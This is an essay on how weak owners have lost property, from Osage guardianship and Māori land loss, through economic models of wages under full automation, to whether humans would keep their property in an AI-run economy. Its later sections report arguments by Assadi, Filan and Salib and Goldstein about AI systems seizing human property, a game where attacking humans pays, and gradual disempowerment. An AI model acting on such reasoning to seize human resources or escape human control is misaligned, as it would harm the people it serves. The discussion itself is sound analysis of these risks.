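Federal law limited Osages' control of their money. U.S. Congress (1921) capped payments to Osages without a certificate at $1,000 a quarter and sent the money for those declared incompetent to their legal guardians. The same act declared every member of the tribe a citizen. According to the website Osage Culture, courts had to appoint a guardian for each Osage of half Osage ancestry or more, and for children even if their parents were alive. The guardians were local white lawyers and businessmen.

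By 1925 a headright paid about $3,350 a quarter. The journalist Schilling writes on History.com that the ward got $1,000 and the guardian pocketed the rest. Guardians probably didn't get all of the rest, because the act ordered the government to invest it for each member. But they had other ways to profit. David Grann's *Killers of the Flower Moon* (2017) describes a guardian who bought a car for $250 and sold it to his ward for $1,250, and cites a government estimate that guardians had stolen at least $8 million before 1925. The government brought corruption charges against about two dozen lawyers who served as guardians, and all the cases ended in settlements.

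A ward could complain only to the county court that had appointed the guardian. One guardian often had several wards, according to This Land Press' *Terror's Legacy*, and five headrights brought in about $67,000 a year. The judges, lawyers and shopkeepers of a small oil town had good reasons not to examine the guardians' conduct too closely.

Some people wanted the headrights as well as the income. An outsider couldn't easily buy a headright but could inherit one, so the surest way to get one was to marry into an Osage family and outlive them. Ernest Burkhart, the nephew of a rich cattleman named William Hale, was married to an Osage woman named Mollie. In May 1921 her sister Anna Brown was found shot dead in a ravine. Their mother died two months later, possibly of poison, and in 1923 a bomb killed another sister, Rita Smith, at home. Each death brought more of the family's oil income to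 Mollie, and her husband stood to inherit from her. Four headrights would have paid almost $50,000 in 1923.

Nobody knows how many Osages were murdered for their money. EBSCO's *Osage Indian murders* gives more than sixty victims between 1910 and 1931, most of them after 1920, while a teaching text from Arizona Courts gives a range from 25 into the hundreds. Local officials solved very few of the cases, and some officials were part of the conspiracy. The tribe asked Washington for help, and the bureau that later became the FBI sent agents. Federal courts eventually convicted Hale and an accomplice, John Ramsey, of the 1923 murder of Henry Roan, Mollie's cousin. Roan had died on restricted land, so the restrictions that marked the Osage as unfit to manage their property also allowed federal courts to take the case out of local hands.

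In 1925 Congress barred people without Indian ancestry from inheriting from Osages of half Indian ancestry or more. It also required the Interior Department to approve new guardians for these Osages and for those without a certificate of competency, according to a guide to land titles from the University of Oklahoma College of Law. These changes targeted the incentive to exploit Osages, and Congress could have made them in 1921. Most Osages kept their headrights during this period. Those under guardianship legally owned a fortune, but their guardians decided whether they could buy a car and how much they would pay for it.

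### What the survivors kept

Farrell, Burow and colleagues, in *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (2021), tried to measure how much land Indigenous peoples lost in what is now the contiguous United States. They compared each tribe's earliest recorded lands with its present lands. The reduction is 98.9% if land shared by several tribes is counted once for each tribe, and 93.9% if it is counted only once. About 42% of the tribes have no recognised land today, and the others hold an average of 2.6% of their former area. The tribes' present lands are hotter and drier than their earlier lands, and less likely to lie over oil and gas.

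The historical figures are rough. Farrell and colleagues counted a whole county as a tribe's land if the tribe had any territory in it, which could exaggerate the tribe's former area, though they think gaps in the records probably make the historical total too small. Even if the true total were half their estimate, the loss would still be about 88%, rather than 93.9%. The figures also combine land lost through conquest, treaties, sales and fraud, so they don't show how much was lost to each.

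Courts have sometimes recognised these losses when it was too late to return the land. *Late Homesteading* (Allen and Leonard, 2024) argues that the government settled farmers on land with doubtful title partly to make the dispossession permanent. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million to the Sioux for the Black Hills, which an 1868 treaty had set aside for them and Congress had taken in 1877. The Sioux refused the money because they wanted the hills back.

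In New Zealand, the Treaty of Waitangi of 1840 guaranteed Māori possession of their land for as long as they wished to keep it. But in 1877 the chief justice called the treaty "a simple nullity", so Māori could not rely on it in court. The government had already confiscated more than three million acres after the wars of the 1860s, some of it from people who had not fought.

Māori lost more land through the Native Land Court, which began converting tribal ownership into individual titles in 1865. At first the court usually named no more than ten owners for each block, even if hundreds of people lived there, and those owners could legally sell it. To defend a claim, families had to pay for a survey and often spend weeks at a distant hearing. Many borrowed from storekeepers and then sold land to clear the debt, much as Tsomah did. By 1939 Māori held about 9% of the North Island and 1% of the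 South Island. They had voted for four seats in parliament since 1868, far too few to stop the sales. Since 1985 a tribunal has been able to investigate claims dating back to 1840, and later settlements have returned some land and money, but only a small fraction of what Māori lost.

### Weak owners who kept their property

We can't use histories like these to estimate how often weak owners lose their property, because a murder or a forced sale leaves court files, while a widow who collects her dividends for forty years leaves historians little to write about. If 950 of 1,000 weak owners die with their property intact, someone who learns about them from lawsuits will mostly hear about the other 50. The cases are also all disputes between humans, who can marry, vote and go to prison, so they are of limited use in forecasts about AI.

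Elderly pensioners couldn't defend their savings by force, but in rich democracies they usually get paid. They vote in large numbers, and younger workers want the rules kept because they expect pensions of their own. That protection isn't complete. In 2008 Argentina's government took over private pension accounts worth roughly $30 billion and gave their holders claims on the state system instead.

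Orphans with trusts are closer to the Osage wards, since someone else manages their money and they can't object. But the same body of law governs the trustees of rich families' money, so judges who let trustees steal would alarm powerful people. An orphan can also sue after growing up, while Osage adults could remain wards for life. Having a guardian did not by itself protect a child's property. *Oklahoma's Poor Rich Indians*, a 1924 investigation, described how guardians and judges had stripped many Native children in eastern Oklahoma of land and oil money.

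Foreign shareholders cannot vote in the country where their property lies, but governments often leave that property alone because they want more investment later. Suppose a government could seize a factory worth $100 million, but the country would then lose future investment worth $8 million a year. At a discount rate of 5%, that loss is worth $160 million, which is more than the factory. At 10%, it is worth only $80 million, so the seizure pays. Governments have often decided that seizure pays. The political scientist Stephen Kobrin counted about 1,500 foreign-owned firms that developing countries forced to give up ownership between 1960 and 1976.

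| Owners | Can they use the courts? | Do stronger owners rely on the same rules? | Do others gain by trading with them? | Do they have a vote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allottees, 1906–1920 | With a lawyer | No | Little | Often only with a fee patent |
| Osage wards, 1921–1925 | Local courts chose the guardians | No | Yes, but fraud paid better | Yes, as a small minority |
| Māori, after 1865 | At great expense | No | Some | Four seats from 1868 |
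| Pensioners | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in large numbers |
| Orphans with trusts | Through others, or as adults | Yes | Little | Not until adulthood |
| Foreign shareholders | Yes, and often arbitration | Often | Yes | No |

Owners evidently don't need a vote to enforce their rights, since orphans and foreign shareholders manage without one. Citizenship didn't protect the Osage, who gained it in the same act that restricted their income. Nor did trade, although local merchants earned a great deal from them as customers. The clearest difference, shown in the third column, is that allottees, Osages and Māori all came under special rules for people like them, so a settler could watch an official break those rules without worrying about his own farm. Six cases chosen for contrast can't prove that this was decisive, and the people who wrote special rules for Native owners already wanted their land.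 But it fits the Coeur d'Alene victory, which depended on persuading lawyers in Washington that a trust patent was a property right like any other.

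## Economic models of human income when machines do the work

Most people own little besides their ability to work, and that ability can lose its value while they still have it. Native American allottees lost their farms to taxes and creditors, but a worker can become poor because a machine does the same work for less. Economists have modelled how far this could go, up to full automation, in which machines can do all economically valuable work, physical and mental. Two results matter most for workers, and they can move in opposite directions: labour's share of total income and the real wage, which is what a worker's pay can buy.

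### A hundred times the machines

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms replace labour with capital. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using about 20% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2.

Suppose one worker and one unit of capital produce 1 unit of output between them, and each earns half. Capital per worker, k, then grows 100-fold. In the standard model with equal weights on capital and labour, and σ for the elasticity,

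capital income ÷ labour income = k^(1 − 1/σ)

With an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is −1, so capital earns a hundredth of what labour earns. With an elasticity of 2, the exponent is ½, so capital earns ten times as much as labour.

| Elasticity | Output per worker | Capital share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, before the increase | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 1% | 1.96 |
| 1 | 10 | 50% | 5.00 |
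| 2 | 30.25 | 91% | 2.75 |
| Unlimited | 50.5 | 99% | 0.50 |

When the elasticity is low, extra capital is like extra hammers for a carpenter. She gets little use from the hundredth, so hammers become almost worthless and her time becomes valuable. When the elasticity is 2, workers get only 9% of output, but their wage is still five and a half times what it was. Extra capital never lowers the wage in this model. At worst, it leaves the wage unchanged, which happens when machines and workers are perfectly interchangeable.

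The evidence so far points to a low elasticity. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been highly substitutable for labour, at least in the United States. The essay also notes that the capital share in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%, which would be an unlikely coincidence if machines could easily have replaced workers.

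### How wages could fall

Wages can fall when machines act as extra workers instead of extra tools. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) writes output in such an economy as

Y = A × F(K, L + M)

where A is the level of technology, K is ordinary capital, L is human labour, and M is the number of machines that can do whatever a person can. Suppose 100 people share 100 units of equipment and earn $200 a day each, and the wage varies with the square root of equipment per worker. If 300 machine workers join them, the wage halves to $100. If firms also quadruple the equipment, it returns to $200.

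*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes a race between automation and capital accumulation that determines wages. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task a person can.) If some tasks are always too complex for machines, wages may rise forever. If the complexity of human tasks has a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. But even in the first case, *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* (Nottingham) points out that high wages give firms a reason to automate whatever people still do. Korinek and Suh also consider reserving some jobs for humans, such as priest and judge. This could keep wages growing, but society would give up more and more output to do it.

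Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, worked out where wages would settle once computers could do any job. He separates bottleneck work, which growth depends on, from supplementary work, which it can continue without. As computing power expands, machines take over all the bottleneck work, and a person's wage approaches the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. Fortune (2026) reports his suggestion that machines may never take over much of what people do today, because it isn't important enough to be worth the computing power.

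Suppose each unit of computing power produces $1 of output an hour, and a computer needs 20 units to match one person. The wage is then $20 an hour. With 100 million workers and a billion units of computing power, labour gets two thirds of all income. With a trillion units, labour's share falls to 0.2%, but the wage is still $20. Better software threatens the wage more than additional computers do. If it cut the number of units needed to match a person from 20 to 2, the wage would fall to $2, unless each unit also became more productive.

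*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that labour can keep a fixed share of income if machines can never do one essential kind of physical work. The proof doesn't cover work that machines can't do yet but will later be able to do. It also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between physical and mental work, which fixes the income share of each in advance.

### Horses, feed and land

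*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* puts the average return to labour at about 20 times what a person needs to subsist. An average worker's wage could therefore fall by 95% and still be enough to live on, though many of the world's poorest workers have no such margin.

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that people would lose their central role in production, much as horses had lost theirs in farming when tractors arrived. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee gave the American figures in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015). The number of horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways spread, but by 1960 only about 3 million were left. In England, according to Gregory Clark's *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the number of working horses peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and had fallen below 2 million by 1924. Clark observed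 that all of those horses could have kept working at some wage, but that wage would not have paid for their feed. Likewise, the two workers who starved in the farm example in the section on theory could not earn enough to cover the cost of their food.

The horses are a good warning against relying on past demand, since sixty years of growth did not predict the next sixty. But tractors replaced farmhands too, and the farmhands found other jobs. Ben Thompson notes in *AI and the Human Condition*, a January 2026 essay in his newsletter Stratechery, that 81% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and only 1% do now. Horses could pull and carry, and once engines did both more cheaply, there was no other work for them. People would be in that position only under full automation, when machines could also do the jobs people moved to.

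The cost of living can also rise above a worker's wage. Suppose a worker earns $40 a day and needs $15 to stay alive, of which $5 pays for the land and energy used to produce her food and heating. If firms that want the same land and energy for data centres bid up the prices tenfold, she needs $60 a day. Korinek and Suh found that scarce resources in fixed supply, such as these, may make a fall in wages worse.

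This is probably a distant danger. Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources receive only about 5% of the world's income. For the price of a typical American house, a person could buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. But Trammell and Patel expect the resource owners' share to approach 100% eventually if people fill the world with solar panels and robot factories.

### Who would own the machines

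People, unlike horses, can own shares in the machines that replace them. In 2013 the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow without strong redistribution, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when capital needed workers, but would be right about a fully automated economy.

The analysis starts from what Americans own now. About 25% have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% owned no stock at all in 2022. The richest 1% hold 54% of the publicly traded shares that households own, the next 9% hold 39%, and the poorer half holds 1%.

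If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the American Gini index for income would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75, the current index for wealth. The highest income index on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. The American index would probably rise even further, because rich and poor people hold different assets. About half of the wealth of the poorer half is in real estate, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house near Kansas City would be of no use in automated production. Shares are distributed more unequally than wealth as a whole, with a Gini index probably above 0.9. The fastest-growing firms may also stay private, so that small investors can't buy into them. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and now hold 19%.

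Differences in saving would then widen the gap. Suppose two families each have $1 million, earning 10% a year. One reinvests everything and the other spends half its return. After 50 years the first has about $117 million and the second about $11.5 million. In the past, saving by the rich pushed interest rates down and wages up, and a family that had spent its inheritance could start again by working, which it couldn't do if its labour were no longer valuable. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up with rich ones, which has been to give underused workers better equipment.

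Trammell and Patel concluded that a steep worldwide tax on capital would be "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality. They don't claim that everyone else would be destitute, and they allow in a footnote that wages might be very high even under full automation.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, agreed that capital's share of income might rise but doubted that it would reach 100%. That would require machines to be perfect substitutes for people, or capital to grow forever, but investors stop adding machines when the return is too low. If a $100,000 robot loses 30% of its value each year because better models appear, and savers want a 3% return, the robot has to earn $33,000 a year to be worth buying. Rapid progress makes machines better at replacing people, but also makes them obsolete sooner. Capital's share might therefore settle at 70% or 80%.

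This correction is fair, but the size of the wage matters more to people with no capital than labour's exact share does. In the earlier example, workers earned more with 9% of a large output than with 99% of a small one.

Albrecht also argued that workers would end up paying the tax. Suppose output is $100, split equally between wages and capital, the elasticity is 1, and savers insist on the same return after tax as before. If the government takes half of all capital income, the return before tax has to double, which happens only once investors cut the capital stock to a quarter of its former size. Output falls to $50 and wages to $25, while the tax raises $12.50. Even if workers receive all the revenue, they have $37.50, down from $50.

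The argument depends on workers having wages to lose. Someone whose labour is worth nothing gains from any money the government pays her, even if the tax that funds it makes the economy smaller. A tax that harms workers early in the transition could therefore be their main source of income by the end.

Ben Thompson questioned whether ownership would matter at all, arguing that if machines can do everything, everyone can have everything. But cheap goods still have a price as long as they use land and energy. In the baker's village, cutting the price of a loaf from $2 to $1 would not have helped the two people with no money. Thompson thought it unlikely that today's property laws would survive in such a world, but without those laws, people without money would depend even more on whoever controlled the machines.

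Thompson's better argument is that people will always want things from other people, such as art, company and conversation. Labour's share of income would then equal the share of spending that goes to human work, so if people spent 30% of their income on human teachers, nurses and musicians, those workers would receive 30% of all income. Trammell and Patel's prediction holds only if buyers accept machine-made alternatives rather than shift their spending to human work as machine-made goods become plentiful. Nobody knows which they would do. Even if Thompson is right, most of the spending would come from people who own capital, so the jobs would go to those whose company or talent the owners liked.

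### Whether an economy needs human buyers

CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026) presents a scenario, not a prediction, in which firms shrink their own market by replacing office workers with AI. The workers spend less, and firms with falling sales cut more jobs. Companies' need for customers, which some people find reassuring, does not prevent the layoffs. By June 2028, unemployment has passed 10%, while official output still looks healthy. The essay uses "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy. According to *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal blaming the alarm on ignorance of macroeconomics.

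Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, built a mathematical stress test of the idea. In the model, people spend 85 cents of each extra dollar from work and 15 cents of each extra dollar from capital. Consumption falls from about 54% of output to 40% when labour's share of income falls from 56% to 36%. Chen acknowledged that 15 cents is below the usual estimates of 30 to 40 cents. At 35 cents, consumption would fall less steeply, from 63% to 53%.

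Chen ran 2,000 simulations with different assumptions. In the median simulation, new kinds of work absorbed the people AI displaced. In about 14%, demand fell short by more than 30%. These results depend on the ranges Chen chose for each assumption. Falling prices could also reduce the harm by letting people buy more with their wages.

A fall in consumption doesn't have to reduce total demand. Suppose an economy produces $100 of output, of which households buy $60 and firms and the government buy $40. If households cut their spending to $40, firms can keep total demand at $100 by spending an extra $20 on robots, chips and power stations. But if firms see weak sales and hold on to their cash, there is a slump. This could easily happen during a sudden change, though governments can respond by sending people money.

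The need for buyers may slow automation for a while, but it gives people without income very little protection. In the long run, an economy can produce for a few rich owners, or for investment that leads mainly to more investment. CitriniResearch notes that machines spend nothing on discretionary goods, but companies that run machines buy a lot of electricity. In Coles and Hammond's model, the landowner eats well while two of her neighbours starve, and she doesn't need them as customers.

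### Harvesting from AI

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood ask how governments could support people in such an economy. They divide the transition into two stages. In the first, labour matters less and less, but humans still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, AI systems use a growing share of resources for purposes other than human consumption.

In the first stage, taxes on wages stop raising enough revenue because labour's share of output falls. A 40% tax raises 22% of output when labour's share is 56%, but less than 4% when it is 9%. Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on taxing consumption and paying everyone an equal sum. A constant 25% tax added to shop prices works like a 20% tax on wages combined with a one-time 20% tax on existing wealth. Rich owners pay it whenever they spend, and it doesn't discourage them from saving. But it would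 leave ownership as concentrated as before, which is Trammell and Patel's main reason for redistributing capital.

A consumption tax raises little in the second stage, because the owners of AI may already have nearly everything they want and reinvest the rest of their income, or AI systems may make the spending decisions themselves. Korinek and Lockwood model an AI entity that owns all the capital and spends part of its output on its own goals. Each year the government takes a fraction τ of what remains and gives it to people. The rest becomes next year's capital.

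A higher tax gives people more now but slows the growth of the capital that later taxes will draw on. If people value next year's satisfaction at β times this year's, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, the part of their total wellbeing that depends on the tax is

ln τ ÷ (1 − β) + β × ln(1 − τ) ÷ (1 − β)²

The first term rises with the tax and the second falls. Their sum is highest when τ = 1 − β, the human discount rate, which Korinek and Lockwood put at about 4%. That tax rate doesn't depend on the AI's productivity or preferences.

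Suppose the capital is worth $100 billion and grows to $120 billion in a year, after the AI's own spending. A 4% tax takes $4.8 billion, so the capital grows by 15.2% a year. An 11% tax takes $13.2 billion, and the capital grows by only 6.8%. The higher tax gives people more for about the first 13 years and less every year after that.

The best tax rate depends heavily on the model's assumptions. If extra consumption loses its value faster as people get richer, they gain less from waiting for growth, and with commonly used figures the best tax is about 11%. A government that discounted the future at 1% would take only 1% a year, leaving far more for people in the next century and very little for anyone alive now. The calculation does not count the AI entity's interests. The model also assumes that a government can tax the owner of everything, which depends more on power than on tax rates.

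Governments could also act before labour loses its value. Korinek and Lockwood list public investment funds that buy shares in AI companies, and "Universal Basic Capital", which would give everyone a stake. A person who already held shares when her wage fell would still have an endowment.

### Wages and jobs in late 2026

The economy of late 2026 is far from fully automated. Labour's share of income in American business outside farming was 56% in 2024, about 19% below its 1960 peak, according to Chen. Most of that fall came before modern AI, and Chen attributes it to globalisation, earlier automation and the rise of a few dominant firms. Trammell and Patel note that in the American economy as a whole, capital's share is lower and has changed less.

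Chen also compared 22 groups of occupations and found that wages grew more slowly between 2019 and 2023 in the groups most exposed to AI. But wages in those groups had also grown more slowly between 2015 and 2019, before the current AI tools existed, and the difference between the two periods could be due to chance. Employment had no clear relationship with exposure to AI.

The clearest sign of change is among people starting work. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found a 13% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI. Their August 2026 update reported no widespread displacement, but by then employment in this young group was 19% below that of their peers. Employers may have had other reasons to hire fewer juniors. Still, the pattern fits a warning in Xupeng Chen's stress test that hiring freezes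 would probably come before layoffs and be harder to detect, because counts of jobs lost don't include jobs that were never created.

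## Precedents and arguments on whether human owners would keep their property

If human work loses most of its value, people might live on income from machines they own. This could last only if they kept a large enough share of the economy, the AI systems running it left their property alone, and courts and governments kept enforcing their claims.

### What became of the landowners

Europe's landed aristocracies entered the Industrial Revolution owning most of the capital and holding most of the political power. Within two centuries most aristocrats were minor figures in the economy, even though canals, railways and factories needed enormous investment, which should have favored the people with the most to invest. In many countries this decline happened peacefully.

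Part of the explanation is that landlords understood farms but not factories. Suppose a field yields £100 a year more than a tenant needs to live on. The landlord knows this, and many families want the field, so she can charge nearly the whole £100. A manufacturer then asks to rent it because the stream beside it could power a mill that earns £1,000 a year. The landlord doesn't know how much the mill could earn, and the manufacturer could rent from her neighbours, who also have streams, so she gladly accepts £200. The manufacturer keeps £800 and builds his second mill with his own money. Human investors would be in the landlord's position if AI systems understood the new industries better than the investors did.

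Buying a small part of everything might not fully protect owners. An index fund mostly holds firms that are already large, while much of the growth in an upheaval comes from new ones, and a firm that needs little outside money may never sell shares to the public. Shareholders also have limited control over what they own, because a manager thinks about one company all day while someone with shares in a thousand companies barely reads the reports. This gap would be wider with AI managers, and people might still hold their shares long after they had stopped making the decisions.

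Even a small leak adds up. If existing owners lose 1% of their share to newcomers in each round of investment, then after n rounds they hold

0.99ⁿ

of the total, or 90% after 10 rounds and 37% after 100. Differences in spending could have the same effect without any leak. If humans start with 99% of all capital and AI systems with 1%, everyone earns 10% a year, and humans spend half their return while the AI systems reinvest everything, the human share falls to 91% after 50 years and 49% after 100.

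Research on wealth in Britain fits a slow dilution of old fortunes better than sudden ruin. Piketty estimates that the value of farmland fell from about four years of national income around 1700 to less than a tenth of one year's income by 2010. Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins, in *Intergenerational Wealth Mobility in England, 1858–2012* (2015), used rare surnames to follow rich and poor families through probate records and found that differences in wealth were still visible five generations later. At the rate they estimated, a family with ten times the typical wealth would have about one and a half times as much as is typical after five generations. Aristocrats also had problems largely unrelated to missing out on new industries. Cheap American grain cut farm rents from the 1870s, and Parliament taxed large estates more heavily from 1894. Landowners whose fields lay in the path of a growing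 city did very well. The Grosvenors, whose farmland became Mayfair and Belgravia, are still among Britain's richest families.

The comparison with AI is weaker in one respect, because the mill owners whose share rose as the dukes' fell were also human. A transfer of property reduces what humans own as a group only if the new owners are not human, and the law currently treats AI systems as property that cannot own anything. Keeping that rule would keep legal ownership with humans, but it wouldn't stop AI managers from making the decisions.

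A falling share also doesn't have to make anyone poorer. If the economy grows by 5% in each of the 100 rounds, it ends up 131 times larger, and owners whose share has dropped to 37% of its starting level are still 48 times as rich as they were. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls this relative disempowerment and distinguishes it from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. But relative disempowerment can lead to absolute disempowerment when people need things in fixed supply, such as land. If the price of land rises in line with the whole economy, those owners can buy only 37% as much land as before, however many manufactured goods they can afford. Tenants with share portfolios are exposed to this risk, unlike people who already own a house and a field.

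### The fear of being next

Human owners would lose much more from confiscation than from dilution. Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AI systems would have a selfish reason not to seize what humans own. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories. He proposes giving AI systems with lasting goals the right to earn wages, make contracts and own property. Humans would no longer own AI systems, but they would keep their land and shares and could live on the proceeds without working.

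Assadi's main example is Alaska, where non-federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because everyone else would then wonder who was next and stop investing. He also cites Soviet Russia, where output collapsed after the Bolsheviks confiscated land and factories. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so it is hard to say how much of the collapse the confiscations caused.

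One argument that humans would keep their property starts from an economy in which AI systems of different abilities divide the work among themselves. If the strongest systems seized human property because humans were useless, weaker systems would see that they too would become obsolete one day and that their own savings could be seized. They might demand higher wages or stop working, and the strongest systems would lose more than they had gained. The argument doesn't require any AI system to like humans or need anything from them.

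In a February 2026 episode of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, titled *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, host Daniel Filan challenged the argument by suggesting that AI systems could respect the property only of those who produce something. Assadi answered that any system expecting to become obsolete would fear that rule. His answer depends on progress continuing and on older systems being unable to keep up through upgrades. Filan thought AI systems might be easier to upgrade than people, in which case humans could be the only ones the rule permanently excludes.

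He also pointed out that AI systems have more to gain from conquest than the 49 states do, because they could run more copies of themselves on any computers they seized from another system. Assadi replied that the victims could destroy their computers, since computers are easier to wreck than land. The two did not settle how well future owners would guard their machines.

Filan also worried that one seizure could set off more. He imagined each AI system having a 0.5% chance of starting to take property. With 100 systems acting independently, the chance that at least one starts is about 39%. Once property is no longer safe, the others have less reason to hold back. Assadi found this somewhat concerning and hoped that AI systems would police one another.

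Assadi acknowledges that his argument would fail if a single AI system far outstripped everything else, because it would have nobody to fear. He puts the chance of the rapid self-improvement that could produce such a system at 5–10%. The argument would also fail if AI systems coordinated so well that they could seize human property together without distrusting one another. He doubts this would happen, because even perfectly rational parties hide information and cannot always bind themselves to keep a promise. A large gap in sophistication also does not always lead to seizure. Amazon's legal and software systems are far beyond anything an ice cream seller on a beach could manage, but Amazon does not take her cart.

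The ice cream seller and Amazon live under the same law, though, and owners who live under a different law can lose their property. The Cherokee had treaties with the United States and had adopted its style of farming and government, but Andrew Jackson's administration took their land anyway. Assadi considers this a mistake that hurt the United States, since other tribes then had less reason to trust its offers. But settlers had no reason to fear for their own farms, either then or in the later allotment cases, and AI systems might feel just as safe under a rule that applied only to humans. AI systems' fear of being next therefore protects human owners best where both hold the same kinds of property under the same rules.

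On AXRP, Assadi roughly guessed that the risk of human extinction or enslavement is 5–10% if governments follow his advice, and perhaps twice that if they don't. He also expects AI systems to eventually control most property whatever people do. His plan would therefore remove the main legal barrier to a decline in humans' share of property, in the hope of making the share they keep more secure.

### Trade as a reason to keep the peace

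In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) want AI systems to have similar rights but rely on trade to protect humans. They begin with a game between humans and a capable AI system whose goals conflict with theirs. Each side can leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
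| Humans leave AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In Salib and Goldstein's model, humans and AI systems each do better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. A treaty wouldn't help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But if AI systems can own property and make binding contracts, the two sides can trade in small amounts, such as some computing power for a vaccine. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained more than 5,000, which exceeds the gain from a successful attack.

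They leave out discounting and write that including it would generally just mean more exchanges. That is true only if both sides are very patient. If each exchange counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, and attacking still yields more. The numbers are invented, so the exact threshold means little, but the result depends on how large the gains from trade are compared with what an attacker could seize. Trade also doesn't remove the danger of mutual suspicion, because a side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by waiting.

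Some evidence suggests that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace, and a finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. But these people all had something to offer one another. Salib and Goldstein concede that if humans have nothing to offer, AI systems would again do best by seizing human resources at once. Humans could sell their land and other resources, but only until the AI systems had bought what they wanted.

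Salib and Goldstein's argument therefore depends on human labour keeping some value, which they think it could do even if AI systems become better at everything. They give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She would give up $500 of legal work to do them, so she pays a slower accountant $300 instead. An AI system might likewise hire people to look after its computers while it did something more valuable. But the lawyer hires help because her time is limited, and an AI system can copy itself instead. If running another copy for the job costs $5, the accountant has to charge less than $5 to get the work. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that copying makes the advantage of hiring people uncertain.

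### How humans have treated weaker parties

Humans have rarely given animals property rights, even though they could easily leave them some land. Salib and Goldstein use factory farming as evidence that people rarely grant rights out of kindness when doing so requires a sacrifice, and conclude that AI systems shouldn't count on human generosity. By the same reasoning, if AI systems behaved as people do, humans with nothing to sell shouldn't count on AI systems to be generous.

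Assadi replies that people don't trade with animals mainly because they can't talk to them. Ants could clean the insides of pipes if anyone could explain the job and the pay. Humans can already make agreements with AI systems, so this barrier wouldn't prevent trade between them. This difference helps explain why people don't hire ants, but it is a weaker explanation of why they kill pigs, since, as Filan pointed out, a pig doesn't need to understand contracts to want to stay alive.

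Assadi added on AXRP that animals don't respect any such rule among themselves, and that most people have never considered that a stronger party might one day judge them by how they treated weaker ones, whereas AI systems would know that better ones were coming. Filan replied that vegetarians are probably a minority even among people who work on AI risk, though more common than in the general population. He was giving his impression and not citing a survey, but if he is right, the prospect of a stronger party has not persuaded most of the people who have thought hardest about it to stop eating animals.

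### States that no longer need their citizens

Humans might keep a legal title that no court would enforce. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments serve people partly because they need them. Rulers who depended on their subjects for taxes, work and military service had reasons to educate them and, eventually, to let them vote. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse orders, and crowds can threaten revolt. If AI systems did the work, generated the taxable profits and staffed the security forces, elections might continue while officials had less and less reason to care about voters. This could happen without anyone planning it, because each government would adopt AI to keep up with its rivals, as each firm would.

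On this account, sending people money solves one problem but worsens another, because the state gains leverage over citizens who depend on its payments. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes, by contrast, has to keep them productive and reasonably willing to pay.

Countries that depend on oil are the closest existing test, since their governments can fund themselves without taxing many people. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. He suggested that their governments bought off discontent with low taxes and public spending, and also spent more on security forces. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that oil states may have been undemocratic for other reasons. They followed countries over time,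 in some cases from the nineteenth century, and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that oil began to hinder democracy only after the 1970s, when many governments took over the industry from foreign companies and kept much more of the money.

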